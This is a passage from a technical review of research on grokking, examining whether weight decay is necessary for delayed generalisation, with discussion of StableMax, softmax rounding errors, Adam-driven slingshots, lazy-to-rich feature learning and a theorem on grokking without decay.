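StableMax does much more than prevent rounding errors. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10 and each of 112 wrong answers has a logit of −10. Softmax gives the wrong answers a combined probability of about 0.00002%, whereas StableMax gives them 48%. A network trained with StableMax therefore keeps a large training loss and a strong gradient long after it has memorised the training data. StableMax's success shows that grokking can happen without weight decay, but it doesn't show that rounding errors were the only obstacle.

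A cleaner test keeps the cross-entropy loss and changes only how the computer calculates it. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, rewrote the gradient above as

−e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m))

which is algebraically the same but doesn't round to zero at large margins. They trained a two-layer network without attention on a² + b² modulo 97, with AdamW and λ = 0. With either version of the loss, test accuracy rose to 61% by about step 1,250. The standard version then reached the rounding limit, and a slingshot cut its test accuracy to 23%. The corrected version continued to 85%.

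Barron and colleagues also explain how rounding sets off a slingshot:

1. The margins of all the training examples in a batch pass the limit, and the gradients nearly vanish.
2. Adam's running average of squared gradients shrinks towards zero.
3. Weight decay or the leftover gradients from the wrong answers push a few margins back below the limit, and those examples' gradients suddenly return.
4. Adam divides the returning gradients by the very small average and takes a huge step.

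The corrected loss eliminated slingshots, which is good evidence for this explanation over Thilak and colleagues' curvature hypothesis. The ε experiment couldn't have distinguished between the two explanations, because a larger ε would prevent slingshots under either one.

Slingshots harmed generalisation in these experiments but seemed to help in Thilak and colleagues' runs. Barron and colleagues attribute the difference to LayerNorm. In a network with LayerNorm before its output layer, a slingshot that enlarges the earlier weights makes each later step smaller relative to them, which effectively lowers the learning rate.

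Rounding is unlikely to be the whole reason why the standard run fails at λ = 0. According to Barron and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues calculated their loss with 64-bit numbers, so the network wouldn't have reached the rounding limit until its margins were about 36.7. Adam's ε may have stopped learning earlier. With the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, normalised steps begin to shrink at a margin of around ln(1/ε) = 18.4, and each further unit of margin makes them almost three times smaller. In some of Prieto and colleagues' runs, a large ε ended learning before softmax collapse did. Barron and colleagues report test accuracy without decay only for a² + b² and a³ + b, so we don't know whether a corrected loss and a much smaller ε would let the standard network grok at λ = 0.

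Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay works mainly by preventing rounding errors and opposing the scaling of the weights. The second role is better supported. Barron and colleagues show that, under AdamW with decay, margins tend to level off near 18.4 at the usual ε, which is above the 32-bit limit of 16.6. With λ = 1 on addition modulo 31, networks trained with the standard loss therefore still had rounding errors, but their average test accuracy reached 94%, compared with 100% for the corrected loss. Decay helped these networks recover from rounding errors but did not prevent them.

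The scaling argument is another possible explanation for why the ℓ1 penalty failed. Scaling up the logits increases large weights more than small ones, and weight decay shrinks each weight in proportion to its size. An ℓ1 penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount, so Prieto and colleagues suggest that it can be too weak to keep the largest weights from growing.

### Squared error and changing features

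A network trained with squared error can't keep lowering its loss by scaling up its outputs, because the outputs would overshoot their targets. Prieto and colleagues use this to explain why several teams saw grokking without regularisation in shallow networks trained with squared error. One example is Gromov's *Grokking Modular Arithmetic* (2023). According to Gning and Dohmatob, Gromov constructed explicit weights that solve modular arithmetic and linked grokking to when a network learns features suited to the task.

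Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay itself by a late change in features. They also found grokking without regularisation in shallow networks with squared error. In "lazy" training, the weights move so little from their starting values w₀ that the network behaves almost like a linear model:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

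Here ∇f(x; w₀) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at the start of training. It acts as a fixed set of features, and training changes only how the model combines them. Such a model can fit the training examples without predicting unseen ones. In the later, "rich" stage, the features change to suit the task, and test loss falls.

Multiplying the network's output by a large constant keeps it in the lazy regime for longer, because it can then fit the data with smaller weight changes. Large starting weights can have a similar effect.

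Grokking can happen this way without weight decay only if the lazy model leaves some training error. Once squared error is exactly zero, so is its gradient, and the features stop changing. A network with high training accuracy can still have enough error to keep changing its features, because it can give the right answer while its outputs are some way from their targets. Mehendale and Chopra's squared-error network is consistent with this, since its delay barely changed when they varied λ a hundredfold.

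Prieto and colleagues found limits to this account when they varied the output multiplier at λ = 0. In a shallow network trained with squared error, which generalised anyway, the multiplier changed how long generalisation was delayed. In a deeper network, or one trained with cross-entropy, no value of the multiplier produced grokking. A late change in features may therefore explain why generalisation is slow, but changing the multiplier can't make a network generalise if it otherwise never would.

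The result for deeper networks is also a problem for Prieto and colleagues' own explanation. Squared error should remove the incentive to scale up the outputs at any depth, yet their networks with more than one hidden layer didn't generalise without weight decay.

### A theorem on grokking without decay

Gning and Dohmatob prove that delayed generalisation can occur at λ = 0 in their model with one weak but reliable feature and d random ones. With labels y of 1 or −1 and random features z from independent normal distributions, the model's output is

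f = uv(εy) + z · w = θy + z · w, with θ = εuv

Here ε is again the size of the useful feature, not Adam's constant. Besides requiring the number of training examples n to be large, the main assumptions are:

- There are fewer random features than examples, and n − d also grows without limit as n grows.
- The useful feature is weak, with ε much smaller than 1 − d/n.
- The weights u and v start equal and non-zero, with θ between 0 and 1.
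- λ is at most of the same order as ε(1 − d/n), and it can be zero.

The proof separates a fast process from a slow one. The random features' weights w quickly settle at values that fit as much as they can of what the useful feature leaves unexplained. Because there are fewer of them than examples, they can't fit everything, and a share of about 1 − d/n of the squared error remains. With λ = 0, that remaining error drives the growth of the useful feature:

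dθ/dt = 2ε(1 − d/n) θ(1 − θ)

If θ starts at θ₀, the time it takes to reach a level δ is therefore

t = ln[δ(1 − θ₀)/(θ₀(1 − δ))] / (2ε(1 − d/n))

Test accuracy depends on θ divided by the norm of w, since the random features only add noise on unseen examples. That norm is about (1 − θ)√(d/(n − d)), so it falls as the model relies more on the useful feature. The formulas give the following values for n = 400, ε = 0.01, θ₀ = 0.001 and no weight decay.

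| Random features d | Early training accuracy | θ needed for 95% test accuracy | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | up to 84% | 0.62 | about 740 |
| 300 | up to 96% | 0.74 | about 1,590 |
| 360 | up to 99.9% | 0.83 | about 4,250 |

Early test accuracy is close to 50% in every row. But with 200 random features, the model fits only 84% of its training labels during the plateau, so this can hardly be called grokking in the strict sense. The results closely resemble grokking only when d approaches n.

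Weight decay hinders generalisation in this model by slowing θ down and by making it settle at 1 − λ/(ε(1 − d/n)) instead of 1. With 395 random features, a λ of about 0.000009 is enough to keep test accuracy below 95%. This happens because the useful feature needs much larger weights than the random features do. Using it fully requires u² + v² = 2/ε, which is 200 at ε = 0.01, whereas the weights that fit the random features have a squared norm of about 9 at d = 360.

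The theorem is hard to apply to modular arithmetic because it requires d to be smaller than n. If there are more random features than examples, they fit every label exactly, no error remains to train θ, and test accuracy stays at chance. With d smaller than n, only the useful feature can bring the model's training loss to zero, so the training data alone determine the solution. The standard network, however, can memorise all its training examples. The theorem shows how a solution can emerge slowly without decay, but it doesn't explain why a network would move away from a memorising solution that already fits perfectly.

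### What "necessary" can mean

The claim that grokking needs weight decay has at least three meanings, and the evidence differs for each.

The narrowest claim is that one set-up needs weight decay. Nanda and colleagues' λ = 0 run supports this for the standard run with everything else fixed, and Xu's results support it for the multi-task networks. Both apply only to the training times tried. Neither shows that only weight decay would work, and the dropout runs show that dropout can replace it in the standard set-up.

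Networks can generalise late without weight decay. Power and colleagues and Thilak and colleagues observed this in transformers trained with cross-entropy, and Prieto and colleagues observed it in a simpler network trained with StableMax. Gning and Dohmatob proved that it can happen in a model with known equations. The ⊥Grad result isn't an example, because those networks generalised without a delay.

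Third, a network may need decay in the practical sense that it would otherwise take too long to reach a given test accuracy. This is often true with cross-entropy loss. Thilak and colleagues cite a result for logistic regression in which gradient descent approaches the largest possible margin for a given weight norm, but the remaining gap shrinks only as 1/log t after t steps. Halving the gap then means squaring the number of steps, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. If deep networks improve at a similar rate, rounding errors or Adam's ε could stop them long before they generalise. The practical claim doesn't always hold, though. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, too much decay prevents test accuracy from ever reaching the target.

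The logistic regression result also makes it unclear what counts as regularisation. Prieto and colleagues describe a related theorem that, in homogeneous networks, gradient descent keeps increasing the margin relative to the weight norm after training accuracy reaches 100%. That ratio is close to what Varma and colleagues call efficiency. The training loss alone can therefore favour the more efficient circuit, even while the norm grows.

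If this implicit bias counts as regularisation, the claim that grokking needs regularisation becomes very hard to disprove, because every optimiser favours some solutions over others. The term is more useful if it covers only pressures that the experimenter adds and can remove. Dropout and weight decay clearly qualify, and so does holding the weight norm fixed. In a preliminary experiment in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, a two-layer network with a fixed weight norm learned addition modulo 97 without weight decay (λ = 0) when its starting weights were eight times their usual size, but not when they were their usual size.

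⊥Grad belongs in the same group because it is close to a fixed-norm constraint, although it adds no penalty. With plain gradient descent, each of its steps is at right angles to the weights, so a step as long as 1% of the weight norm increases that norm by only 0.005%.

Neither StableMax nor slingshots limit the norm, so those runs remain counterexamples under this narrower definition. They may still depend on an implicit preference for efficient circuits. Gning and Dohmatob's model doesn't require even that preference, since its useful feature prevails despite needing far larger weights.
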